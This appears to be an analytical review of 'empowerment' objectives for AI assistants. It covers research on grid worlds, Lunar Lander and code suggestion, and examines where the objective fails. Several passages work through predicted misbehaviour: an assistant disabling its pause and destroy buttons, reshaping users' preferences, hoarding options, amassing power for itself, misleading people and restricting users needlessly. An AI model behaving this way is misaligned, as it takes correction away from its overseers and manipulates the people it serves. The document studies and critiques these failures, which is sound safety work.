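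It is harder to decide which policies the set should include. If it includes everything that is physically possible, almost everyone scores close to zero, since a strong neighbour could lock most people in a room. Leaving out policies that the law or an effective safeguard prevents gives a more useful figure, but the figure then depends on how well these protections work. It is also unclear whether to include justified refusals, such as an assistant's refusal to unlock a medicine cabinet for a child. List and Valentini describe republican freedom as *moralised*, meaning that a constraint counts only if it is wrongful. Their own conception is not moralised, so it would count the locked cabinet as a constraint even if locking it is right.

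The minimum also ignores how likely the worst policy is, so it should accompany the ordinary value, not replace it. Neither figure covers everything wrong with depending on a master. Someone who has to stay in another's favour may avoid complaining or disagreeing, so an evaluator who lists these as available actions will overstate what the person can do.

### Does the person know about the options, and want them?

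A person may have an option but be unable to use it because they don't know the code for a keypad or believe an unlocked door is locked. An assistant that tells them the door is unlocked makes that option usable, but the capacity under the true dynamics stays the same. A value calculated from the person's own beliefs would rise, but it would rise just as much if the assistant falsely said a locked door was unlocked. A calculation that uses the true dynamics but includes only plans the person knows how to carry out would rise only when the information was true.

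People can also know all their options and still not choose freely. Foster describes three ways Jill might become a teacher although she would have preferred engineering. Her society might remove engineering from her options, a village leader might pressure her into sharing his preferences, or an official might make the choice for her. An AI assistant could similarly leave engineering jobs out of her search results, persuade her that she is unsuited to them, or accept a teaching post in her name.

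Empowerment can detect the missing jobs if the calculation includes only options Jill can find. It can also detect the official or the assistant that decides for her, because her own actions then no longer affect the result. It does not detect the persuasion, because she could still apply for and get any of the eight jobs, and so still has 3 bits.

The "situational disempowerment" in *Who's in Charge?* is a harm of this last kind. The paper examines real conversations with an AI assistant for signs that users could come away with distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or plans that conflict with their values. A user could suffer all of these without losing any bits of empowerment, while a failed internet connection would remove many bits without distorting the user's beliefs or values.

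Some options are unwelcome even to people who understand them. Critics of Cannell's proposal to build AI systems that empower humanity point out that people often accept restrictions for the sake of safety, such as fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs and sockets that cover live wires. Cannell replies that these restrictions increase empowerment in the long run, because death, disability and addiction take away far more options than the restrictions do.

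The critics answer that this requires a model of human irrationality, since a perfectly rational person would not need the fence. Cannell disagrees, arguing that a child may not understand the danger but an AI system does, and that it should calculate the child's empowerment from its own, better model of the world.

The critics are mathematically right on this point. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could choose actions, including those that give a harmful action a probability of zero. Removing an action that does harm only when the person takes it can therefore never raise empowerment. A better model of the stairs does not change this, because the calculation still assumes that the child could use the landing without ever stepping off the edge by mistake. To show that the fence helps, the model has to include the chance that the child will fall while trying to do something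 else.

The same applies to people who restrict themselves. Suppose someone can spend the evening in four ways, one of which is gambling online, and considers asking an assistant to block the gambling sites. If they always do what they intend, the block lowers their empowerment from 2 to 1.58 bits. But if, without the block, they end up gambling 30 per cent of the time when they plan to do something else, their empowerment is only 1.17 bits, and the block raises it to 1.58. Cannell is right that self-restriction can be empowering, but the result depends on an estimate of the person's self-control. An assistant that underestimates it will find reasons to restrict people who need no help.

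Even a correct estimate does not show whether the block respects the person's freedom. The number of bits is the same whether the person asked for the block or the assistant imposed it, and whether it lasts a month or forever. A report on such a restriction should therefore state who asked for it and whether the person can lift it.

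## Training an assistant to raise a person's empowerment

A user's empowerment, measured in bits, can be used to train an assistant as well as to judge it. During training, the assistant earns a reward whenever the user's empowerment rises.

The main attraction is that the assistant does not have to know what the person wants. In most research on assistance, the machine infers a goal from the person's behaviour and then helps with that goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can fail: the person may not behave as the assistant's model predicts, or their real goal may be missing from the list of candidates. In its example, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that one. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because it is too small for the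 person, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

The objective also affects how the assistant helps. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path. Du and colleagues want an assistant that clears the path, so that the person still decides where to go.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques explain in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) why raising a person's empowerment might help when that person's goals are completely unknown. Staying alive, gathering resources and avoiding dead ends are useful for a wide variety of goals, so supporting them is the best choice without other information. They add that this is not guaranteed to work in the worst case.

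The case for training an assistant to raise empowerment is strongest when keeping options open interferes little with the person's actual goal. Suppose a user is equally likely to want any of four rooms, and the assistant can unlock either a group of three or the fourth room alone. Unlocking the three gives the user more bits of empowerment and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. But if the user is walking towards the fourth room, making it 60 per cent likely to be the goal, unlocking the three succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. An assistant that maximises only empowerment would ignore where the user is walking and still unlock the three.

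### Cannell's argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell made a much bolder claim in 2022: a safe AI system does not need a detailed model of human values, because "It simply needs to empower us." He argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for artificial general intelligence (AGI).
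3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. He considers convergence intuitively obvious and well supported, and thinks a drive for empowerment must be useful if convergence is real. He also expects any AGI to need a model of the world that includes itself and other agents. A designer could then run the same empowerment calculation on a person's predicted state instead of the system's own.

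The argument depends mostly on its first step. Cannell claims that as planning horizons grow, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge on gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. If so, an assistant could help someone gain these without knowing their final goals. Turner and colleagues' theorems give this some support, but they concern optimal agents and most reward functions, not the particular goals of one user. The plans must also eventually diverge, because people save money to spend it on different things. Cannell accepts this in his replies to comments on the essay, where he suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

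One commenter doubts that an AI system would learn a robust enough concept of empowerment. The commenter understands the word, but has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell replies that designers would build the objective in, so the system would not have to learn it as a concept. He acknowledges that the system would still have to locate the right person in its learned model of the world. He points out that a selfish AGI would face the same problem, but that does little to help someone who is trying to build an assistant.

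Cannell also acknowledges that, if the argument succeeds, an altruistic system would begin by gathering power for itself, since power would help it to empower people later. Observers would therefore find it very hard to tell the system from a selfish one by its words or actions. Even if the fourth statement is true, it identifies only how the two designs differ, not whether people would be happy with an AGI that maximised their empowerment.

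### From game companions to a lunar lander

Researchers had worked on objectives of this kind for several years before Cannell's essay. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed *coupled empowerment* for computer-game characters that accompany a player. As Du and colleagues summarise it, the method combines the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the companion's influence over the player. The last quantity rewards the companion for being able to affect the player, whether or not the effect is welcome. For example, a companion with the only key to the player's cell has 1 bit of influence over whether the player gets out.

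Salge and Polani (2017) replaced this third quantity with the person's influence over the robot. They offered the resulting set of three quantities as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself. The person's empowerment replaces protection, their influence over the robot replaces obedience, and the robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation. These quantities can conflict, for example when someone orders a robot to switch itself off permanently.

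Du and colleagues regard both proposals as conceptual, and set out to test the idea with real users. Their assistant maximises

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,E_{\text{person}},$$

where R_original covers anything unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment.

The first experiment used a simulated person in a grid world, trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. To estimate the person's empowerment, the assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

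| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers it from all possible cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises sampled empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

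Goal inference was as reliable as empowerment, and faster, when the assistant had a short and correct list of goals. With a long or wrong list, the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block forever, which gave the assistant no new evidence. A real person would probably point or complain, so the 50 and 55 per cent figures may exaggerate how badly goal inference would do in practice.

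Sampling was too slow for training alongside real people, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the end states instead. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If all reachable points are equally likely, someone who can reach only two, 10 metres to the left or right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100. Someone who can also reach every whole metre in between has 4.39 bits but a variance of 37.

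Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with a program that could override their commands. Its input included their last 20 commands but not the location of the landing site. One version earned rewards only for the game's outcome, chiefly for successful landings. The other also earned 0.001 times the variance of the lander's final position over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first version and 33 per cent with the second.

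The improvement was large and statistically significant, but it is weak evidence for an objective that ignores goals, because both programs received a reward for landing. The variance also described the lander, which the person and the program controlled together. Players said the second program steadied the craft but left them less sideways control. They still rated it higher on average for giving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. When the weight on the variance was too high, the program tended to override the player and hover.

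### The blocked tunnel

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator or a list of the other agent's possible actions. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and they measure its "choice" in one of three ways:

- *discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after k steps;
- *entropic choice* is the entropy of that future state, H(S_{t+k} | s);
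- *immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice equals effective empowerment in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one it also counts random variation as choice. The screen of random pictures would score 6.64 bits instead of 0. The weakness of immediate choice is that it is highest when the leader has no preference. With five actions, a leader who has no idea what to do and picks at random scores 2.32 bits, while one who takes the best action 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time scores only 0.32.

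The researchers tested the first two measures in a small grid world. In one scenario, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor, which gives weight to the leader's later choice, learned to stand on the switch without any information about the apple.

In another scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end tunnel. The leader needed no help, but a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood in the entrance for the whole episode, so the leader never reached the apple.

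A simplified version shows why. Suppose a three-cell tunnel leads off the middle of one side of a three-by-three-cell room, and the leader can stay or move in four directions. If the leader waits at the end of the tunnel, it can reach only two cells in one step, or 1 bit. If the helper blocks the tunnel's first cell, the leader waits in front of it and can reach four cells, or 2 bits. With k = 1, the helper therefore scores higher by blocking the tunnel. With k = 12, the leader can reach all 12 cells from the end of an open tunnel (3.58 bits), but only the 9 cells of the room if the helper blocks it (3.17 bits), so the helper scores higher by leaving the tunnel open.

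Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend a long horizon and a high discount factor, which worked in both scenarios. Cannell also attributes the blocked tunnel to too short a planning horizon. These settings are a good solution for a grid that an agent can cross in 12 steps, but how long the horizon must be depends on the environment. The researchers could check their settings because they knew where the apple was. Someone who trained an assistant because they did not know the user's goals could not check the settings this way.

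Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method with its published code and found it even more sensitive to the horizon. Across horizons from 1 to 12, the helper opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the tunnel free only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both scenarios. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixed the helper's own options with the leader's.

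In more complex games, the researchers trained helpers only on immediate choice, which takes less computation. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand beside an apple together, the helper did about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than those trained on the leader's reward, probably because choice changes at every step while the leader's main penalty comes only when an opponent catches it. In both games the researchers calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, so these results do not show that a helper could have learned it by watching the leader.

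In a third experiment, which had no map, a helper distributed three kinds of resources to two consumers with different tastes. Attempts to consume something failed 34 per cent of the time when the helper handed out resources at random. When it maximised the consumers' choice, the failure rate fell to between 7 and 8 per cent, about the same as for a helper that knew their tastes.

By 2024, contrastive estimation had made it practical to train assistants on effective empowerment itself. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested an assistant trained this way in Du and colleagues' grid world. On the easiest version, it learned more slowly than their method but eventually earned a similar reward. On harder, more crowded versions, it did significantly better, while Du and colleagues' method, which had once freed the simulated person in every trial, did worse than an assistant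 that acted at random.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

All these results come from grids and games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but continue past the point where the programmer would have done something different, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair it. An assistant could ask what the programmer wants, but questions interrupt the work.

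The Empower method sets how long a suggestion should be. It cuts off a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability p of each token (a word or a fragment of one) that follows. Each token adds −log₂ p bits to a running total. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold η (eta), and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that text.

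Suppose a programmer has written "for i in", and the rest of the program continues like this:

| Next token | Probability | Bits added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| n | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| total | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| += | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.55 |
| price | 0.20 | 2.32 | 4.87 |

With η = 0.32, which Ellis and colleagues used with simulated programmers, the suggestion ends after the colon, and the programmer decides what the loop should do. With η = 4, which they used with real people, it continues up to "+=" and so settles part of what the loop does. The first threshold admits only text to which the model gives a probability of at least 80 per cent, while the second admits text with a probability as low as about 6 per cent, which may not be obvious at all.

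The connection to empowerment is an inequality. Let X be the next token the programmer writes and F the text at some later time. The effective empowerment of writing that token, given the text so far, is

$$I(X;F) = H(X) - H(X \mid F) \le H(X).$$

If the next token is easy to predict, H(X) is small, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. Ellis and colleagues cannot calculate H(X) without knowing how the programmer chooses tokens, so they estimate it as −log₂ of the probability that the language model gave the single token that appears in the program.

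The inequality justifies skipping predictable text, but it does not show that the programmer has much influence where the suggestion stops. A token, such as a word in a comment, may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. As with Cannell's echo command, the calculation still counts the choice of token as influence, because the later text contains whatever the programmer typed.

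The estimate is also rough for a single token. If the programmer writes the same thing 99 per cent of the time, and one other thing the rest of the time, the true entropy is 0.08 bits, but the estimate is 0.01 bits in the common case and 6.64 in the rare one. Small amounts also add up. In a run of tokens that each have a probability of 98 per cent, the total reaches the threshold of 0.32 after ten tokens, so the suggestion ends even though there is nothing to decide.

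Ordinary empowerment, with the maximisation, would not have worked here. Suppose the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion and then types one of V possible tokens, or else declares the program finished. These actions lead to 2V + 1 different texts for any non-empty suggestion. The one-step capacity is therefore log₂(2V + 1) for both a good suggestion and nonsense. Distinguishing the two requires an assumption about what programmers usually write, which Empower gets from the language model.

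In practice, Empower trains an assistant to write what it is fairly sure about and stop when it becomes unsure. The rule is sensible, and empowerment is a motivation for it, but nothing in the training measures whether the programmer ends up with more influence.

### Simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model acting as the programmer. The model could accept or reject each suggestion, then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table compares Empower with the most successful alternative in each case. The alternatives included untrained assistants, some with a length limit, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

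| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Problems solved with Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six combinations, although the gap of 2 percentage points in the fifth row could easily be chance. Its gain over assistants trained on 20-token continuations averages 117 per cent with the Gemma programmer and 98 per cent with the Llama programmer. The preprint's abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline, which these results do not support. Only one combination comes close to that figure, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training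 LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits it.

Acceptance turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. With the Llama programmer, an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens had 54 per cent of its suggestions accepted, compared with 32 per cent for Empower, but the programmer solved far fewer problems with it (15.6 against 28.2 per cent). Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives nothing for a wrong program and multiplies the credit for a correct one by

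$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \;+\; 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}.$$

A correct program that required the programmer to read 400 tokens and write 200 scores 0.87. Empower led on this score too.

The simulation favours an assistant that stops early, because the simulated programmer cannot change code once it is in the program. One mistake in a long suggestion therefore ruins the program, whereas a person could fix it. The published comparison does not include a programmer working alone, so it ranks the assistants without showing that any of them helped. Although the method is meant to learn from people's writing, the programs used for training came from the same language model that simulated the programmer.

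The study with real people avoids some of these problems. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the chance that at least 14 would pick Empower if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Counting equally lopsided results against Empower doubles this to 0.031, still below the usual limit of 0.05. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could well be chance (p = 0.24).

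| Per participant or suggestion | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown to each participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was thus about 2 percentage points higher, or 31 per cent in relative terms. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, they accepted about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from Empower, but its suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent from the other assistant.

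The participants clearly preferred Empower, but this could be because its suggestions were rarer, shorter or more cautious. A simpler assistant that stopped whenever its confidence fell below a threshold might have pleased people just as much, but the study did not include one. The reported results also don't show whether people solved more of the problem or finished sooner.

### Longer tasks, other people and harder optimisation

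In both studies with real people, each participant used an assistant briefly, in a task with a known aim. That is a reasonable way to test whether an assistant gets in the way, but it is little help in measuring how options grow or shrink over months. A programmer who leaves all the routine code to an assistant may have more time for design, or may slowly lose the ability to notice errors in that code. To find out, researchers could randomly assign programmers to different assistants for several months, then test what they can do with and without the assistant.

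Neither study measured the participants' empowerment before and after, so better landings and happier programmers are only indirect evidence that it rose. No one besides the participants had a stake in the outcome, but in Yang and colleagues' simulations, helping one person can take options from another. Landing a spacecraft and passing a set of tests also have independent measures of success. Without such a measure, an assistant could raise the empowerment score by giving a person influence nobody wants, such as control of the board of useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, individual power or goal revelation is a safe objective by itself.

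The assistants also optimize the measure only weakly. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues gave the variance a weight of 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. Ellis and colleagues' assistant imitates text that a fixed rule selected beforehand, so it does not search for ways to raise a score. They think this kind of training could extend to agents that act on a person's behalf whenever the next action is predictable. Such an agent would have many more ways to affect its user than a programming assistant that can only offer the next few words.

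## How maximising a person's empowerment fails, and the alternatives

The more an assistant can do for its user, the more ways it has to raise the user's empowerment score without helping. Commenters on Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* described several of these, and Cannell answered most of them. Heitzig and Potham have since proposed a different objective, which avoids some of the failures but introduces others.

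### Options that a person wants to use up

A voucher for any one of eight meals gives its owner 3 bits of empowerment until the owner uses it, and 0 bits afterwards. An assistant whose reward at each step is the owner's empowerment therefore gets more reward the longer the owner waits to eat, even though the voucher is useful only because the owner will eventually choose a meal.

One commenter gives the examples of a tourist who boards a submarine and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree. Both give up most of their options for a while to do something they want. The same commenter points to Du and colleagues' lunar lander, where too much weight on the person's options made the assistant hover instead of landing.

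Cannell replies that the lander game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a safe landing would keep more options open than hovering. He also argues that much apparent spending is an exchange, since the submarine trip costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell friends. Both replies work where the person's choice leads to new options, but they don't cover a meal that someone eats alone, which Cannell accepts as a real conflict.

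His main reply is to use empowerment for the long term and learned human values for the short term, as mentioned earlier, which explains the "almost" in his title. In his mathematical sketch, plans that maximise empowerment converge on plans that serve the person's real values as the discount factor approaches 1. The voucher is a counterexample, because with a discount factor close to 1 the person loses little by postponing the meal, but it is still wrong to leave the voucher unused forever.

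Separating the short term from the long term also requires a cutoff. The commenter objects that an early cutoff makes the assistant short-sighted, a late one makes it hoard, and any fixed date causes odd behaviour around it. Some of the most important ways to give up options, such as having a child or giving away a fortune, also belong to the long term.

The hardest case is the end of life, because death reduces empowerment to zero. The commenter JenniferRM asks how a system that maximised her empowerment would react if she decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell answers that a system that maximised only her empowerment would favour keeping her alive. He defends this result with the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted someone to prevent his death, and once he had it, he would probably accept a cure.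 This argument is strong when the wish to die has a treatable cause, but much weaker for a terminally ill patient who refuses another operation after long thought, and empowerment does not distinguish between the two cases.

An assistant that hoarded options would keep people from finishing their plans. It would let their savings grow while those plans stalled, and delay bookings to get one more confirmation. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how many of their own plans people complete with and without the assistant.

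### Changing the person

Another commenter says an AI system could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday making the person want power more, so that the person gathers more from Tuesday onwards. The commenter does not see how an empowerment formula would favour the first option. Charlie Steiner adds that such a system gives no weight to what people would use their power for, and would prefer them to want power as an end in itself.

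Changing what someone wants changes which states they go to, though not the capacity of the state they are in. Suppose a person in the five-cell corridor likes the view from cell 1, where two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. An assistant that persuades them to prefer the centre, where it is 2.32 bits, gains 0.74 bits on every later step. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment could also gain by making the person less sure of what they like, because the actions of someone with settled habits carry little information into the future.

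Cannell gives two main answers. An AI system that surpasses people could create wealth for them more easily than it could turn them into better earners. It would also have to preserve their identity, because it could calculate a person's empowerment only by finding the same person in the predicted future. But Steiner points out that identity would then only constrain the search, so the system would look for the most powerful future person who still passes as the original.

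The first answer depends on how much effort each method takes, and persuasion can take very little. A few sentences about the view from cell 3 might be enough, and the assistant could create wealth as well. Cannell himself expects that using "clever words" to influence people towards greater empowerment would be an easy early step, and that the system would eventually aim to change some aspects of their minds. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest.

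To detect this, researchers could randomly give some people an assistant and others none, and ask both groups what they want before and after. A shift towards saving, status and postponement only in the group with the assistant would be a warning. A designer could also calculate the reward as if the person's preferences had not changed since the assistant arrived. The assistant would then gain nothing by changing them, but it might also get no credit for helping someone discover a new interest.

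### A flattering model of the world

An assistant calculates its score with a model of the world, so it can raise the score by making the model more optimistic. In the earlier example of a menu with 100 items, a model that assumes people always pick the item they want gives them 6.64 bits of individual power. The person in that example gets the right item only 17 per cent of the time and has 1.51 bits when the exponent ζ is 2. If the reward has any influence on how the model learns, the assistant can gain about 5 bits by overestimating the person's accuracy, without helping them.

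Keeping the reward away from the model's training removes this incentive but not every error. Suppose an assistant compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The plan with the highest estimate will on average look 1.25 bits better than it is, because it is the one the assistant overestimates most.

An evaluator can compare predicted success with actual success. In the menu example, the model predicts 100 per cent and the recorded rate is 17. This test can miss predictions that make themselves true, a problem that Heitzig and Potham consider unavoidable for models that guide decisions. For example, if a model predicts that users will accept the standard setting, the assistant may stop showing them the others, and users will then accept it. Heitzig and Potham suggest asking the model counterfactual questions.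 An evaluator could also show the hidden settings to a random sample of users.

### Power held on someone's behalf

Suppose an assistant has 100 days. It can give a person 1 extra bit of empowerment every day, for a total of 100 bit-days, or it can improve itself for 50 days and then give 3 extra bits a day, for a total of 150. The second plan scores higher, although the person gets nothing for the first 50 days. With no fixed end date, the assistant may have a reason to keep extending the self-improvement phase. Cannell expects even an altruistic system to go through an early phase of gathering power like this.

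To detect an assistant that keeps gaining control without ever giving people more options, evaluators could track how much it controls and how many options people would have if it stopped working. If its control grows for months but those options do not, people have only the prospect of gaining options later. Cannell proposes testing systems in closed simulations, where the plans of helpful and selfish systems might diverge sooner, and examining the systems' internal workings.

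He also argues that a system that seeks a person's empowerment would want to give that person power over the system itself. He sees no need for *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it, if its objective is already right. JenniferRM replies that if she has to negotiate with the system to get something she validly wants, the design has already failed. Her point is stronger, because the failures above are reasons to doubt that the objective is right. A person's control over the assistant adds to their empowerment, but a maximiser will take that control away whenever its model predicts that the person would gain more empowerment in other ways.

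### Heitzig and Potham's objective

One commenter imagines an AI system that forces a person to sit at a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because each message leads to a different future, but they cannot tell which message leads where. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 futures, their empowerment is 9.97 bits. If each future is a goal and the person can only guess, their chance of attaining any given goal is one in 1,000, and their individual power with ζ = 2 is −9.97 bits.

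Heitzig and Potham build on individual power for this reason. They first presented an objective for AI systems in 2025 and reworked it in 2026. In both versions, they start from desiderata, conditions that a good objective should satisfy, and look for formulas that fit. The 2026 version combines the individual power I of all people at one moment as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where h runs over the people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects those with little power. Among the desiderata are that names must not matter, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, and that gains for one person must not be able to make up for every loss to another.

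The assistant that can roll a cart into a bystander's passage shows the effect. Suppose each place that a person can reach is a goal, so that individual power equals the number of bits, and ξ is 1:

| | Sum of bits | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|
| Cart stays: user 2 places, bystander 4 | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Cart moves: user 6 places, bystander 1 | 2.58 | −0.22 |
| Cart moves: user 9 places, bystander 1 | 3.17 | −0.15 |
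| Cart moves: user has unlimited places, bystander 1 | unlimited | 0 |

Nine places are enough to tip the plain sum, but under the new formula no gain for the user is large enough.

This protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last bit. With ξ = 1, that is one other person. If two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2, the formula gives a higher score to taking the third person's last choice away. To protect one person against a million beneficiaries, ξ would have to be about 20.

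The next step covers time and uncertainty:

$$D = 2^{-\eta P(s_t)} + \gamma_r\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+1})} + \gamma_r^2\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+2})} + \dots, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big].$$

The sum D has one term for the present and one for each later moment, and γ_r discounts the later ones. The parameter ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty, and η (eta) penalises uneven power over time. For example, if η is 1 and there is hardly any discount, having 2 bits at each of two moments scores better than having 1 bit at one and 3 bits at the other.

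Each additional person or moment adds a positive term to one of these sums, which lowers the score. Two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2 bits, but three such people have only 1.42 bits. The formulas therefore give sensible comparisons only between futures with the same people and the same length. An assistant that used them to compare other futures would have a reason to prevent births or to prefer a future that ends early. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in large applications but do not solve them.

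### Why the maximisation is soft

The assistant does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses action a with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta\, Q(a)},$$

where Q(a) is the long-term power it expects after the action and β sets how strictly it maximises. With β = 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than the alternative is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham soften the choice because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser could push these to extremes.

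Softening helps most when the score is only slightly wrong. If a flaw in the model overrates a harmful action by 10 bits, the same rule makes that action 2^50 times as likely as an equally good alternative. Even when the score is right, softening makes the assistant take the worse of two actions about 3 per cent of the time if they differ by 1 bit.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a person and their goal, a green square. The assistant did not know that the square was the goal, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

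The result shows that the objective can produce useful help when the person's goal is unknown, but assistants in Du's and Franzmeyer's experiments had already learned to open doors and clear paths with simpler objectives. The grid also had only one person in it, so the test could not show how the objective distributes power. The 2026 paper has no experiment, and its predictions about behaviour rest on small mathematical examples and hypotheses.

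### Predicted behaviour

Several of the predictions are attractive. Unlike an assistant that maximises empowerment, this one would limit the length of a menu. For the person in the menu example, the formula gives a limit of about 19 items.

It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. One request for confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting the intended action from 0.89 to 0.96, but a second loses more value through delay than it gains by preventing mistakes. The 2025 paper recommends two requests for the same figures because it does not discount the round that succeeds. A small modelling choice can therefore change how often the assistant interrupts people.

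The assistant would also have a reason to tell people what it will do. In the 2025 model, a person expects the assistant to take the worst action that it has not ruled out. Suppose the person wants either task A or task B and has two buttons. If the assistant commits to a task for each button, a fully rational person has 1 bit of individual power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person can only guess and has −1 bit. An assistant that ignores the buttons and always does task A leaves the person with 0 bits, which is more than if it responded to unlabelled buttons.

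Heitzig and Potham also list less welcome predictions. The assistant might mislead people about each other. For example, if two neighbours will each help to build a bridge only if they believe the other will, an assistant could falsely tell each that the other has already agreed. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, because it could understand research results that they cannot.

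An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment might refuse to let people pause it. In one of the 2026 examples, a person has 100 bits of power while the assistant is active and 90 while it is paused. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because pausing the assistant is one of the possible goals. The assistant leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in eleven steps. It usually disables a second button that would destroy it, because the loss of power would be permanent.

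When people have a lot of power, the assistant leaves the pause button working roughly when the chance of a pause at each step, multiplied by the bits of empowerment lost during the pause, is below 1. An assistant therefore accepts fewer pauses if it believes it is more useful. One that believed it provided 50 bits instead of 10 would disable the button if it expected a pause more than about once in 50 steps. People are also likely to press the button more often when they distrust the assistant, which is when they most need the button to work.

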